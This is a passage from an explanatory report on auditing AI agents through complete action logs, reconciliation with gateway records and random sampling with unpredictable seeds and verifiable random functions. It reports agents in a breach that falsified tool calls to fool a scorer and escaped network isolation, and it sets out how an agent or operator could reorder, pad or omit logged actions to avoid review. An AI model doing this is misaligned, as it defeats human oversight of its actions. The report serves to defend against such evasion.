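Gemini caught more altered records than any other reader, but it also rejected two in five clean records. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked outright whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 answered no for 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and for 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and for 11 of 14 honest ones, so it rejected honest records at a higher rate.

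### Comparing two records in both directions

The second record in these tests consisted of two logs made outside the harness, at points that a harness cannot avoid. One log captured the harness's traffic with the AI model, and the other captured the processes the harness started and the files it changed. The team compared these logs with the harness's own record, checking for entries in either that were missing from the other.

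An external principal might find, for example, that the operator's log lists 20,000 actions for the day while the gateways' records list 20,030.

1. Fix the period and the kinds of action to compare. Write down in advance which entries may legitimately appear in only one record, such as a command that failed before it reached a gateway.
2. Match the entries one to one, using a shared identifier if there is one, and otherwise details such as the time, the recipient and the hash of the file. Suppose 19,980 match.
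3. List the gateway entries with no partner in the log. There are 50, and each is an omission until the operator explains it.
4. List the log entries with no partner at the gateways. There are 20. They may be inventions, or real actions that took a route without a gateway.
5. Settle each leftover entry from further evidence, or count it as harmful.

Comparing only the totals would have suggested 30 missing actions instead of 50. An operator could also make the totals agree by adding harmless entries to the log, which would take up places in the sample. One-to-one matching reveals those additions in step 4. An altered entry leaves two unmatched records, the false version in the log and the true version at the gateway.

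Matching depends on detail that some logs lack. Zhao and colleagues note that a current draft internet standard for agent identity requires a log to include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor with a log without arguments might be unable to tell which of two emails sent in the same minute was missing.

Dai and colleagues also showed why each entry should count only once. They gave an AI model the matching rules and asked it to get invented passages past them. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the rules required only that the sentence had occurred at some point. A stricter version, which let each genuine passage count once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

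The most convincing test used the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, because the team had fixed its matching rules before any of them took place. The comparison detected all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 changed passages and 29 of 30 omissions. It also correctly detected missing content in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

An earlier test, on runs with a DeepSeek model, went less well. It detected 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the team had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms arose because the harness never sends a run's final output back to the model, so that output was missing from the log of model traffic. An operator that sets up reconciliation should probably expect many false alarms at first too. The principal should see every exception the operator then adds, because an exception could also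 hide an action.

These runs all lasted seven minutes or less and involved five harnesses and fourteen tasks. Matching would be much harder for a company whose agents work for days through dozens of systems.

### Actions that bypass both records

Reconciliation can't detect an action that is missing from both records. This might happen if an agent uses a tool that writes no log and reaches the internet by a route that avoids the gateway. Zhao and colleagues list this among the limits that remain even with good records. Dai and colleagues addressed it by confining each of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs to a network whose only exit was the recording proxy, and no connection bypassed the proxy. But OpenAI had also intended to isolate its agents from the internet before the Hugging Face breach, and they got out through a flaw in the internal server that supplied their software packages.

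Statisticians sometimes estimate how many people two counts both missed by assuming that the counts miss people independently. In the example above, if all the leftovers are real actions, the log missed 50 and the gateways missed 20. Independence would then imply that about 50 × 20 / 19,980, or 0.05, actions are missing from both. This estimate is reassuring if actions go missing by accident, but it is useless against an agent that avoids being recorded, because such an agent will try to avoid both records.

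A second record can also contain the same falsehood as the first. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of model traffic also recorded a pass. The log of processes still held the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. A principal therefore needs records of what agents did to other systems, as well as records of what passed between the agents and their models.

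An operator that can rewrite both the log and the second record can make them agree, so Dai and colleagues assumed an honest operator. They could test this assumption for the GPT-5.5 runs because the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched their log exactly. A company that rents its models can use the same check, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own models, so they also control the provider's copy. Their principals would need records held by outsiders, such as a cloud host, a bank or an email recipient's mail server.

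### Transcripts from the Hugging Face breach

Outside investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found both false and missing log entries when they examined the Hugging Face breach. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified.

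Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw little sign of attempts to deceive people. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

For sampling, a falsified entry is in one way worse than a missing one. It replaces the real action with a fake one that has its own sequence number and a valid hash. This would leave no gap in the sequence numbers, and a reviewer who drew that entry would be judging an action that never happened.

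OpenAI, however, wrote in its own technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be correct if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one the investigators' transcripts came from. In that case, an outside assessor would want to see both logs.

Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some broke off early, and others lost material when the agent's computing environment reset. To measure the gap, Wijk and colleagues used a copy, supplied by OpenAI, of an unauthorised message board through which the agents had communicated. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and probably the right agent for six more, but could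 not trace the last one.

The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Seven of the 100 sampled actions were untraced, so at 95% confidence the transcripts could be missing up to about 13% of the board's activity.

At an earlier stage, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Message tracing suggested that these held a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis at larger scale, put the share at roughly 30%, then invited the investigators back and gave them the much fuller set. OpenAI seems to have acted in good faith throughout, but its first selection still left out most of the relevant activity, and the investigators could measure this only because they had the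 message board to compare it with.

The board was an imperfect second record because it came from OpenAI and some agents communicated through other channels. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board's contents, but could not rule it out.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* covers events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring a system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation.

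According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the postponement to these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Compliance with Article 12 does not prove that a log is complete. Zhao and colleagues observe that the article requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who must write them. A company could apparently comply with a log that only its own agent software writes. The duty also depends on what a system is used for, so an AI company's internal coding agents may well not be covered.

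### What a principal can demand

Gapless sequence numbers are the easiest protection to add. The component that allows an action should give it the next number before the action takes effect, and the operator should report the last number when the log closes. A gap in the numbers then shows that an entry was deleted, and a log that ends before the reported last number was cut short. When many agents work in parallel, each run can have its own counter, but the runs need numbers as well, or the operator could leave out an entire run without creating a gap. If the runs had been numbered, the Hugging Face investigators would have known from the start how many they had not received, though not which ones mattered.

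The numbers are much less useful if the agent's own software assigns them, because an action that the software never logs never gets a number. So the principal should also require a second record at every gateway that consequential actions must pass through, such as the mail server, the network proxy, the code repository and the payment system. The team that runs the agents must not control these gateways. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely reconciling its record with the agent's log. The second record should keep only the fields needed for the comparison, because a full copy of everything the agents handle would create a privacy risk.

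Gateways lose data too. In another part of the email example, an hour of the authorization server's log disappears when the firm moves its storage, and the status of an email from that hour can't be determined. The gateways' records therefore need sequence numbers too. If each gateway also sends the principal a hash of every entry as it writes it, the operator can't later rewrite both records to agree. The operator could still tamper with a gateway before the entry is written, so records held by other companies are especially valuable.

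Spot checks can find routes that nobody thought to put a gateway on. The principal starts from something an agent changed, such as a file in a released product, an email in a customer's inbox or a charge on a cloud bill, and asks the operator for the matching log entry. The principal has to draw these effects at random from a source the operator did not prepare. Otherwise the operator could include only effects it had logged.

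A few hundred spot checks can't rule out a small share of unlogged effects. If 1% of effects had no log entry, 300 checks would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. So if all 300 checks found a log entry, the principal could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of effects are unlogged. If each action had one such effect, there could still be about 200 unlogged actions on a day with 20,000 logged ones, more than the 150 harmful actions that a clean sample of 400 can't rule out. Lowering the 200 to 20 would take about 3,000 checks, so automatic reconciliation has to do most of the checking.

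Some harmful actions, such as reading a confidential file without changing it, leave no altered product, email or bill to trace. To catch an agent reading the file, the principal needs a record from the server that held it.

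## Where the random seed comes from

Even a complete log is of little use if someone knows in advance which entries the monitor will review. The second premise, that no interested party could predict or steer the seed, rules this out. Whether it holds depends mostly on who supplies the seed. It also matters who could block the draw by withholding the seed, and who can check afterwards that the seed was genuine.

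### A seed from one of the parties

The operator could choose a seed each morning, send the principal a commitment to it and open the commitment in the evening. This would prevent the operator from switching seeds after a bad draw. But the operator would know all day which 400 action numbers the monitor would review, and could arrange the log around them.

Suppose the operator knows the seed in advance, and an agent is about to take a harmful action that would be number 7,000, which the seed selects for review. The operator's software has another agent read a harmless file first, so the harmful action becomes number 7,001. On average, 0.4 of the day's 20 harmful actions would land on a selected number, so on 94% of days the operator would need at most one extra file read. The log would still be complete and truthful. An agent that found the seed could do the same.

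Election auditors have the same worry. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues warn in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) that someone who knows the seed before the order of the ballots is fixed might arrange for the selected ballots to support a dishonest outcome.

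The external principal could supply the seed instead. It commits to a value before the day begins and reveals it after the operator has handed over the root of the day's log, so the operator can't arrange the log to suit the seed. This is probably the best solution if the principal is the only party that needs convincing. In that case, the principal doesn't need the commitment and can generate a random number after receiving the root.

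The commitment shows everyone else that the principal did not choose the seed after looking at the list, but it does not show that the principal chose the seed at random. If one team's agents always work at night and usually produce actions 15,000 to 16,000, a principal that tried a million seeds in private could raise the number of that team's actions under review from 20 to about 40. The principal could also leak the seed to the operator, perhaps because the operator pays its fees, and the commitment would still open correctly. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that when a single auditor draws the sample, outsiders have to trust that auditor not to collude or make mistakes.

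### Flipping a coin by telephone

If the operator and the principal make the seed together, neither has to trust the other. The idea goes back to *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), in which Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. Neither will accept a coin flip that only the other can see.

Blum's method uses large prime numbers, but small ones show how it works:

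1. Bob picks two primes, 3 and 7, and sends Alice only their product, 21. (Both primes must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.)
2. Alice secretly picks a number, say 5. She squares it, divides by 21 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 4.
3. Four numbers below 21 would have given that remainder: 2, 5, 16 and 19. A standard formula, the Jacobi symbol, gives 5 and 16 the label +1, and 2 and 19 the label −1. Bob can work out all four numbers because he knows the primes, but he can't tell which one Alice picked. He guesses a label and tells her.
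4. Alice reveals the 5. Bob confirms that its square leaves a remainder of 4, and both of them can see whether he guessed the label correctly. A correct guess counts as heads and a wrong one as tails.

Bob can't do better than chance because the 4 is equally consistent with both labels. To change her number after hearing his guess, Alice would need one with the other label, and finding it would amount to factoring the product. The difference between her number and such a replacement always shares a factor with the product. For example, 5 − 2 is 3, and 19 − 5 is 14, which is divisible by 7. Blum's primes had 80 digits each, and he assumed that 1,000 of the fastest computers of 1980 could not factor their product within five years. Computers can now factor products of that size, but salted hash commitments serve the same purpose.

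To create a seed, the operator and the principal would each choose a long random number, exchange commitments to the numbers, then open the commitments and add the numbers. With single digits, if the operator chose 7 and the principal chose 5, the sum would be 12 and they would keep the last digit, 2. Whatever digit the operator chooses, a random digit from the principal makes all ten results equally likely, and vice versa. Silva and colleagues extend this to any number of parties for assigning court cases, where the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge can all contribute. Each party signs its commitment and reveals its number only after it has received and checked everyone else's commitment. As in the design for verifiable tax audits, one honest party is enough to make the result random.

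Each commitment should also include the name of the party making it. Otherwise the operator could copy the principal's commitment without knowing what was in it, wait for the principal to open it, and copy the opening too. The two digits would always be equal, so their sum would always be even.

### The last party to reveal

One party has to open its commitment last. If the operator goes last, it already has the principal's number, so it can compute the seed and see which 400 actions are selected before anyone else can. If the sample contains a harmful action, the operator can claim a server fault and ask to start again.

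In the running example, an honest draw misses all 20 harmful actions with a probability of 0.67. With one free retry, the operator gets caught only if both draws include a harmful action, and the probability of that is 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.11. The probability of missing all 20 therefore rises to 0.89, and a second retry would raise it to 0.96. An operator that did this regularly would report faults on about a third of the days with 20 harmful actions, and the principal would probably notice within a month. If the operator did it only once, on the day that mattered, the reported fault would look like any other fault.

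In Blum's scheme, Alice learns the result first, and he notes that if she dislikes it she might claim that Bob's message never arrived. His solution was a judge who demands all the signed messages and forces the parties to finish.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that the parties can't get rid of this advantage by exchanging more messages. Suppose a protocol has r rounds, and each party sends one message per round. Then one of the parties has a way of quitting early that shifts the other's result by at least

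ε / (4r + 1),

where the shift is the distance of the probability of heads from one half, and ε measures how much more often than half the time two honest parties end up with the same result. If they always agree, ε is 1/2 and the minimum shift is 1 / (8r + 2). That is 10 percentage points for one round and 1.2 for ten rounds. Getting the minimum below 0.1 points takes 125 rounds.

The proof uses the answer each party would announce if the other stopped responding at a given moment. Before the first message, these two fallback answers are independent, so they match only by chance. By the end, they nearly always match. The chance of a match must therefore rise at some message, and at that message one party knows something about the result that the other's fallback answer doesn't yet reflect. A cheating party follows the protocol until then, looks at the result it is heading for, and decides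 whether to quit immediately or one message later.

Actual protocols did considerably worse than this minimum. Cleve's best scheme flips many coins and takes the majority, so quitting spoils at most one coin, but its bias falls only with the square root of the number of rounds. According to Beimel, Omri and Orlov's *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, the best known protocols stayed at about that level for more than two decades. At that rate, reducing the bias to 0.1 percentage points would take on the order of a million rounds.

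However, Cleve's theorem assumes that the honest party must announce a result even after the other has quit, which an external principal doesn't have to do. The contract can specify that if the operator fails to open its commitment, the audit fails or all 400 selected actions count as harmful. The operator then gains nothing by quitting, though an honest operator will occasionally be penalized for a real server fault. The principal could also agree to reveal last, in which case it, rather than the operator, could quit after seeing the result. This matters less if the principal mainly wants to find harmful actions, but it could still use the option to target a particular team.

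Cleve found that the limit also applies to larger groups if at least half of the members may cheat. For groups with fewer cheaters, protocols with negligible bias already existed under standard cryptographic assumptions, because the honest majority can finish the draw without the members who quit.

### Dice

Some US states generate seeds for their election audits by rolling dice in public. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting in November 2025, one for each digit of the seed. State rules set the meeting for the 13th day after the election, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025). The seed goes into a generator based on SHA-256, so anyone can recompute the selection.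 Ottoboni and colleagues add that only people who watch the audit can confirm that officials pulled the right ballots.

Texas used dice in November 2026 for its first audit of this kind, and the state livestreamed the selection (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). In Pennsylvania the same month, ten state employees took turns rolling the dice (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Georgia opened its ceremony to the public in May 2026, and twenty participants each rolled one die (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*, 2026).

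The standard reference is *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* by Cordero, Wagner and Dill. Dice are easy to understand, which matters when the public has to accept the result, but Cordero found that some election officials worried that dice would be associated with gambling. Officials also chose simpler methods over technically better ones.

Rolling too few dice helps an attacker in the same way as taking the seed from the clock, because it leaves few possible samples to compute in advance. *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (Rescorla, 2009) treats an audit as a game in which the attacker chooses what to corrupt, the auditor chooses what to check, and the attacker wins if the two choices don't overlap. With three dice, there are only 1,000 possible samples. Nearly every action number appears in at least one of them, but some appear in only six or seven instead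 of the usual 20. An agent that used the 20 rarest numbers for its harmful actions would cut the chance of detection from 33% to 14% or less. *A "Sum of Square Roots" (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (Rivest, 2008) proposed fifteen dice, and Colorado uses twenty, which give 10^20 possible seeds, far more than anyone could try.

Having twenty people roll one die each is less secure than having each person contribute a full-length number. If 19 of them colluded and fixed their digits in advance, the one honest die would leave only ten possible seeds, and 82% of the action numbers would not be sampled under any of them. If people roll in turn, the last person could also cheat by controlling the die while an accomplice with a laptop computes the ten possible samples. The chance that all ten contain a harmful action, leaving them no clean sample to choose, is about 1 in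 60,000. Both kinds of cheating are far-fetched in front of a camera, but the organisers can prevent the second entirely by rolling all the dice at once.

A dice ceremony suits an election, which happens a few times a year, but an AI company that closes a log every evening would need one every day. It could hold one each Friday for the week's logs, but then a harmful action might go unreviewed for a week.

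### Lottery numbers and share prices

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, chooses volunteers at random for the committee that nominates its leaders. Its procedure, RFC 3797, takes the randomness from events that happen anyway. According to Karamuk and colleagues, the organisers publish the list of candidates and announce which public figures they will use before those figures exist. Educated Guesswork gives lottery results and the low-order digits of share prices as examples. The last digits matter because the first ones are easy to guess. A share that costs $187.43 today will probably still cost between $100 and $200 tomorrow.

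This method is appealing because nobody has to organise anything and anyone can look up the figures years later. A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, which is enough to make Rescorla's attack nearly useless. But someone inside the lottery might be able to rig it, and a trader might change the last digit of a share price by placing an order just before the market closes. A large AI company could afford many such trades. Using several unrelated figures makes manipulation much harder.

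The announcement also has to be precise, because exchanges correct prices, newspapers misprint them and lotteries postpone draws. If the rule doesn't specify which publication counts and what happens after a correction, the operator may be able to choose between two seeds, which gives it the same advantage as being allowed to retry.

### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes fresh random values on a fixed schedule, so it can supply a seed every evening or every minute. The US standards agency, NIST, runs one. According to Karamuk and colleagues, its guidance for audits is to publish a statement of what the audit will cover, wait for a later beacon value, and hash the two together to get the seed. Two audits that use the same beacon value then get unrelated samples.

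Outsiders can check which value NIST published but not how NIST made it, so they have to trust that nobody at the agency picked the value or passed it on early. Relying on NIST may well be acceptable for an audit of an AI company, since NIST has little to gain from a clean report. It would be harder to justify if the operator were a government agency or the principal were a foreign regulator.

drand avoids reliance on a single organisation. The League of Entropy, a group of independent organisations, runs it as a network of computers, or nodes, and its "quicknet" service publishes a value every three seconds. The nodes make each value by jointly signing the number of the current round. They use a *threshold signature*, in which each node holds a share of the signing key. A set minimum number of nodes can sign together, and a smaller group can't.

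Suppose a key of 7 is split into shares so that any two of three nodes can use it. Each node's share is a point on the line 7 + 3x. Node 1 gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, node 2 gets the value at x = 2, which is 13, and node 3 gets the value at x = 3, which is 16. The key is the line's value at x = 0. One share reveals nothing about the key, because lines with any value at x = 0 could pass through that point. Two shares determine the line, so nodes 1 and 2 can compute 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, and nodes 2 and 3 can compute 3 × 13 − 2 × 16 = 7. In drand, each node uses its share to sign the round number, and the network combines the signatures in much the same way, so the nodes never have to assemble the key. The hash of the combined signature is the random value.

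Many ordinary signature schemes would be unsuitable because they let the signer produce any number of valid signatures on the same message. A dishonest group of node operators could generate thousands and publish the one whose hash they preferred. drand uses the BLS scheme, in which each message has exactly one valid signature under a given key. The signature is the same whichever nodes take part, just as nodes 1 and 2 got the same 7 as nodes 2 and 3. An operator who dislikes the coming value can refuse to sign, but the other nodes will produce the same value anyway. If too many refuse, the value arrives late or not at all, but they can't change it.

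If enough nodes colluded to reach the threshold, they could compute future values at any time and sell them to an operator, which could then arrange its log accordingly. Uniqueness would prevent the nodes from steering the values, but preventing prediction still depends on most nodes being honest. Anyone can check an old value against the network's public key without contacting the network. Karamuk and colleagues also watched two public relays over 240 rounds and saw no value appear early.

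The operator and the principal have to name the round in advance. Quicknet produces 28,800 values a day, and an operator that could name the round afterwards could choose any of them as the seed.

### Ethereum's RANDAO and delay functions

Some public sources of randomness have the last-revealer problem. The blockchain Ethereum, for example, produces random values through RANDAO. The network appoints a series of participants, called proposers, to add one block each, and RANDAO combines the values those blocks carry. A proposer can't choose its value, because the value is a signature that others can check. But the proposer can withhold the value by skipping its turn and giving up the reward for the block.

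The last proposer in a series can compute the result with and without its own contribution and choose between the two. In the running example, this is equivalent to one retry, and the chance that all 20 harmful actions escape rises to 0.89 again. Someone who controls the last three turns can choose among eight results, which raises the chance above 0.999. An operator that isn't a proposer could pay one to skip a turn. Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO as a source for audit samples for this reason.

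A *verifiable delay function* removes the last party's advantage by making the result slow to compute. It takes a known number of steps that have to happen one after another, so using more computers doesn't help. Anyone can still check the answer quickly. One common design repeatedly squares a number, divides by a fixed divisor and keeps the remainder. Starting from 3 with a divisor of 35, the series runs 9, 11, 16 and so on. In practice the divisor has hundreds of digits, and nobody must know its factors, because they would provide a shortcut.

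Suppose the parties have one minute to publish their numbers, and the seed is the output of a delay function that takes an hour to run on the combined numbers. The last party must decide whether to publish long before it can learn how its number would affect the sample. If it stays silent, the others go ahead without it, and it gains nothing. The parties don't need to exchange commitments first. The protection depends on nobody having much faster hardware than the designers expected, but the margin is large, because a machine ten times as fast would still need six minutes.

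### A quantum source

The newest kind of beacon gets its randomness from quantum physics. Kavuri and colleagues described one, CURBy, in *Nature* in 2025. It runs a Bell test, which measures pairs of entangled photons at separate stations. The results at the two stations are correlated in a way that would be impossible if the photons had carried predetermined answers. This is evidence that the results were unpredictable even to someone who had built the equipment, provided that the stations could not signal to each other and chose their measurements independently.

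Raw measurements are only partly random, so CURBy puts them through an extractor, a function that condenses them into a shorter and almost perfectly random value. The extractor also needs a small random input. According to Karamuk and colleagues, CURBy commits to its inputs first, then takes this extra randomness from a later drand value. The laboratory therefore can't tailor its data to the drand value, and drand's nodes can't compute the final result in advance because they don't have the data.

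CURBy probably offers more protection than audits of AI agents need, because an operator could far more easily leave 50 actions out of the log than predict an ordinary beacon. The laboratory might also see a result before publishing it and withhold it, so an audit that used CURBy would need a rule for missing values.

### Choosing and combining sources

| Source of the seed | Who can predict it | Who can steer it | Who can block it | Who can check it |
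|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's committed seed | Operator, or an agent that finds it | Operator, when choosing it | Operator | Anyone with the commitment |
| Principal's committed seed | Principal, and anyone it tells | Principal, when choosing it | Principal | Anyone with the commitment |
| Both parties' numbers combined | Only the two together | Last to reveal, by quitting | Either party | Anyone with the signed messages |
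| Numbers combined through a delay function | Only all contributors together | Only someone with far faster hardware | No single contributor | Anyone |
| Dice | Nobody, if the dice are fair | Someone who can control the dice | Organisers | People who watch |
| Lottery and market figures | Insiders at a rigged lottery | Lottery insiders, large traders | Lottery or exchange | Anyone |
| NIST's beacon | NIST | NIST | NIST | Anyone, but only what NIST published |
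| drand | Enough colluding nodes | Nobody, once the key exists | Enough nodes refusing to sign | Anyone |
| RANDAO | Last proposers, shortly before | Last proposers, by skipping turns | Only a large share of the network | Anyone |
| CURBy | Laboratory, just before publication | Laboratory, by withholding results | Laboratory or drand | Anyone with the published records |

drand seems the best single choice for a log that closes every day. It is also possible to use several sources at once, as Educated Guesswork suggests, by joining their values in a fixed order and using the result as the seed. The seed is then unpredictable as long as one of the sources is. Every added source is another party that can hold up the draw, though, and a source that reveals its value last may be able to quit after seeing the outcome.

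A sensible order avoids most of this:

1. The operator closes the day's list and sends its root to the principal.
2. The principal opens a random number to which it committed that morning.
3. Five minutes later, drand publishes the value for a round that both parties named in advance.
4. The seed is the hash of the root, the principal's number and the drand value.

If the operator bribed enough drand nodes, it would know the third ingredient early, but it still couldn't prepare many versions of the list and keep the best one, because it wouldn't learn the principal's number until its list was fixed. The principal has to reveal its number before it can know the drand value, so it can't quit because it dislikes the sample. If it doesn't reveal the number, the parties can go ahead with the other two ingredients, and the principal gains nothing by withholding it. To steer the draw, the principal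 would have to collude with enough drand nodes to learn the value early. Even then, it could only choose whether to reveal its number.

All of this happens after the agents have finished work for the day. A public seed doesn't work for a monitor that has to decide within seconds whether to review an action, because an agent could read the seed too. Such a monitor needs a selection rule with a secret key.

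## Verifiable random functions

A monitor that selects actions while the agents are still working has to keep its selection secret from them. Flow Foundation's *What is a random beacon and why do we need it* explains that on Flow, a blockchain, an attacker who can predict a sample can follow the rules until a favourable one comes up. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes the same weakness in a method for checking a language model's computation layer by layer. If the selection is fixed, a cheat who knows it can alter a layer that nobody will check, however much the change affects the output.

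Drawing the sample after each action solves only part of the problem. drand publishes a random value every three seconds, so a public rule could use it to decide whether to review each action moments after the action enters the log. The agent couldn't predict the decision, but it would learn it as soon as the monitor did. If its last step escaped review, it could continue with its plan. If the step was selected, it could stop, or add an innocent explanation to the log before the reviewer got there.

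If the monitor is an AI model, it is safer to have ordinary software compute the selection than to tell the model to pick 2% of the actions at random and keep its choices secret, because models do this badly. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers asked AI models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. When the requests had no identifiers, four models selected none in 384 answers. Across 2,304 answers, the models chose review 78 times, and every choice followed a pattern in the identifier, such as a request number divisible by 100. The researchers had designed the identifiers to expose such patterns, but an agent that knew of the patterns could use them to avoid review.

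The sampling software could hold a secret key, apply a keyed hash to each action number, and select the action if the result falls in the lowest 2% of possible values. This would prevent anyone without the key from predicting the selection, but also from checking it. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) points out that the key holder could announce any value without fear of detection. Publishing the key would let everyone check past values, but also predict future ones. The paper introduced the verifiable random function (VRF) to solve this problem by letting the key holder prove that one value is correct while keeping the others hidden.

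### Definition and properties

A VRF consists of three algorithms:

- *Key generation* produces a private key and a matching public key.
- *Evaluation* takes the private key and an input, and returns a value and a proof.
- *Verification* takes the public key, the input, the value and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

Micali and colleagues require three properties. *Verifiability* means that verification accepts the results of honest evaluation, apart from a negligible chance of error.

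*Uniqueness* means that for any public key and any input, the holder can prove at most one value, even if it chose the key dishonestly. Publishing the key therefore commits the holder to the whole function, with only one provable answer for each action number, including numbers the agents haven't reached yet. Rescorla's design for tax audits, in Educated Guesswork, relies on the same property. With salted commitments, the tax authority could list one person a thousand times, and each entry would look different. A VRF gives each person only one coded value, so duplicates would be visible.

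*Pseudorandomness* is defined by a game. An attacker receives the public key and may request values and proofs for any inputs. It then names a new input and receives either the true value or a random string, with equal probability. It may ask about other inputs before guessing which it received. The function is pseudorandom if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time. In an audit, an agent could see the decisions on its first 6,999 actions, with all the proofs, and still have no useful information about the decision on action 7,000. This guarantee applies only to those without the private key, and only if the key was properly random.

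Micali and colleagues also considered building on older techniques. The key holder could commit to the key of an ordinary keyed function and give a zero-knowledge proof for each value, which would show that the value is correct and reveal nothing else. But such proofs require either an exchange of messages each time or a random string that both sides trust, and a VRF needs neither. Trust in the string matters because a key holder who picks it badly may be able to prove several values for one input, and if the verifier picks it badly, the proofs may reveal information about the key.

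### Why an ordinary signature will not do

A digital signature resembles a VRF in that only the key holder can sign an action number, anyone can check the signature, and its hash looks random. But many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, so the key holder could redraw by signing the same action number again. Dishonest drand nodes could do the same if drand used such a scheme. At a 2% sampling rate, one signature is enough to keep action 7,001 out of the sample 98% of the time, while getting it selected takes about 50 signatures on average.

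In some schemes, the signer derives its random number from the key and the message, so an honest signer always produces the same signature. But a dishonest signer can choose a different number, and whoever checks the signature can't tell. Micali and colleagues conclude that verification must accept at most one signature per message, whatever the signer does. The BLS signatures that drand uses meet this condition, as do certain RSA signatures if the signer generated its keys properly. Hashing such a signature gives a VRF.

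### The elliptic-curve VRF

The specification *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (RFC 9381), by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes one VRF based on RSA and another based on elliptic curves. The elliptic-curve proofs are 80 bytes long, compared with 256 bytes for RSA with a 2,048-bit key.

For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding x copies of a point B gives the point xB. A computer can do this in a fraction of a millisecond even if x has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from B and xB. The private key is a number x of that size, and the public key is the point Y = xB, where B is a fixed point that everyone uses.

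To evaluate the function, the key holder does the following:

1. Hash the input to a point H on the curve.
2. Multiply this point by the private key to get Γ = xH.
3. Choose a secret number k for this proof and compute kB and kH.
4. Hash Y, H, Γ, kB and kH together to get a number c.
5. Compute s = k + cx, and keep the remainder after dividing by the size of the group of points.

The proof consists of Γ, c and s, and the output is a hash of Γ. Steps 3 to 5 prove that the same x turns B into Y and H into Γ. To verify this, the principal computes sB − cY and sH − cΓ, hashes the results with Y, H and Γ, and checks that the hash equals c. A correctly generated proof passes because sB is kB + cxB and cY is cxB, so sB − cY is kB. Similarly, sH − cΓ is kH.

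This example shows the arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 12 in place of the points, and all sums wrap around at 13. Anyone could find the private key here by division, which the real curve prevents. If B is 2 and x is 5, then Y is 10. If the input hashes to H = 7, then Γ is 35, which wraps around to 9. If k is 4, then kB is 8 and kH is 28, which wraps around to 2. If the hash of all these gives c = 3, then s is 4 + 3 × 5 = 19, which wraps around to 6.

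The principal receives Γ = 9, c = 3 and s = 6. It computes 6 × 2 − 3 × 10 = −18, which wraps around to 8, and 6 × 7 − 3 × 9 = 15, which wraps around to 2. These match the key holder's 8 and 2, so the hash gives 3 again and the proof passes.

Suppose the key holder dislikes the output it gets from 9 and claims that Γ is 10. Only one value of c would satisfy both of the principal's equations. But c comes from a hash of Γ and the other points, so the holder has to choose those points before it can learn c. On the real curve c has 128 bits, so each attempt to cheat succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^128.

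k must stay as secret as the private key x, because anyone who learns k can compute x as (s − k) / c. In the toy example this is 2 / 3, which equals 5 because 3 × 5 wraps around to 2. The specification derives k from the private key and the input so that a faulty random number generator can't expose the key.

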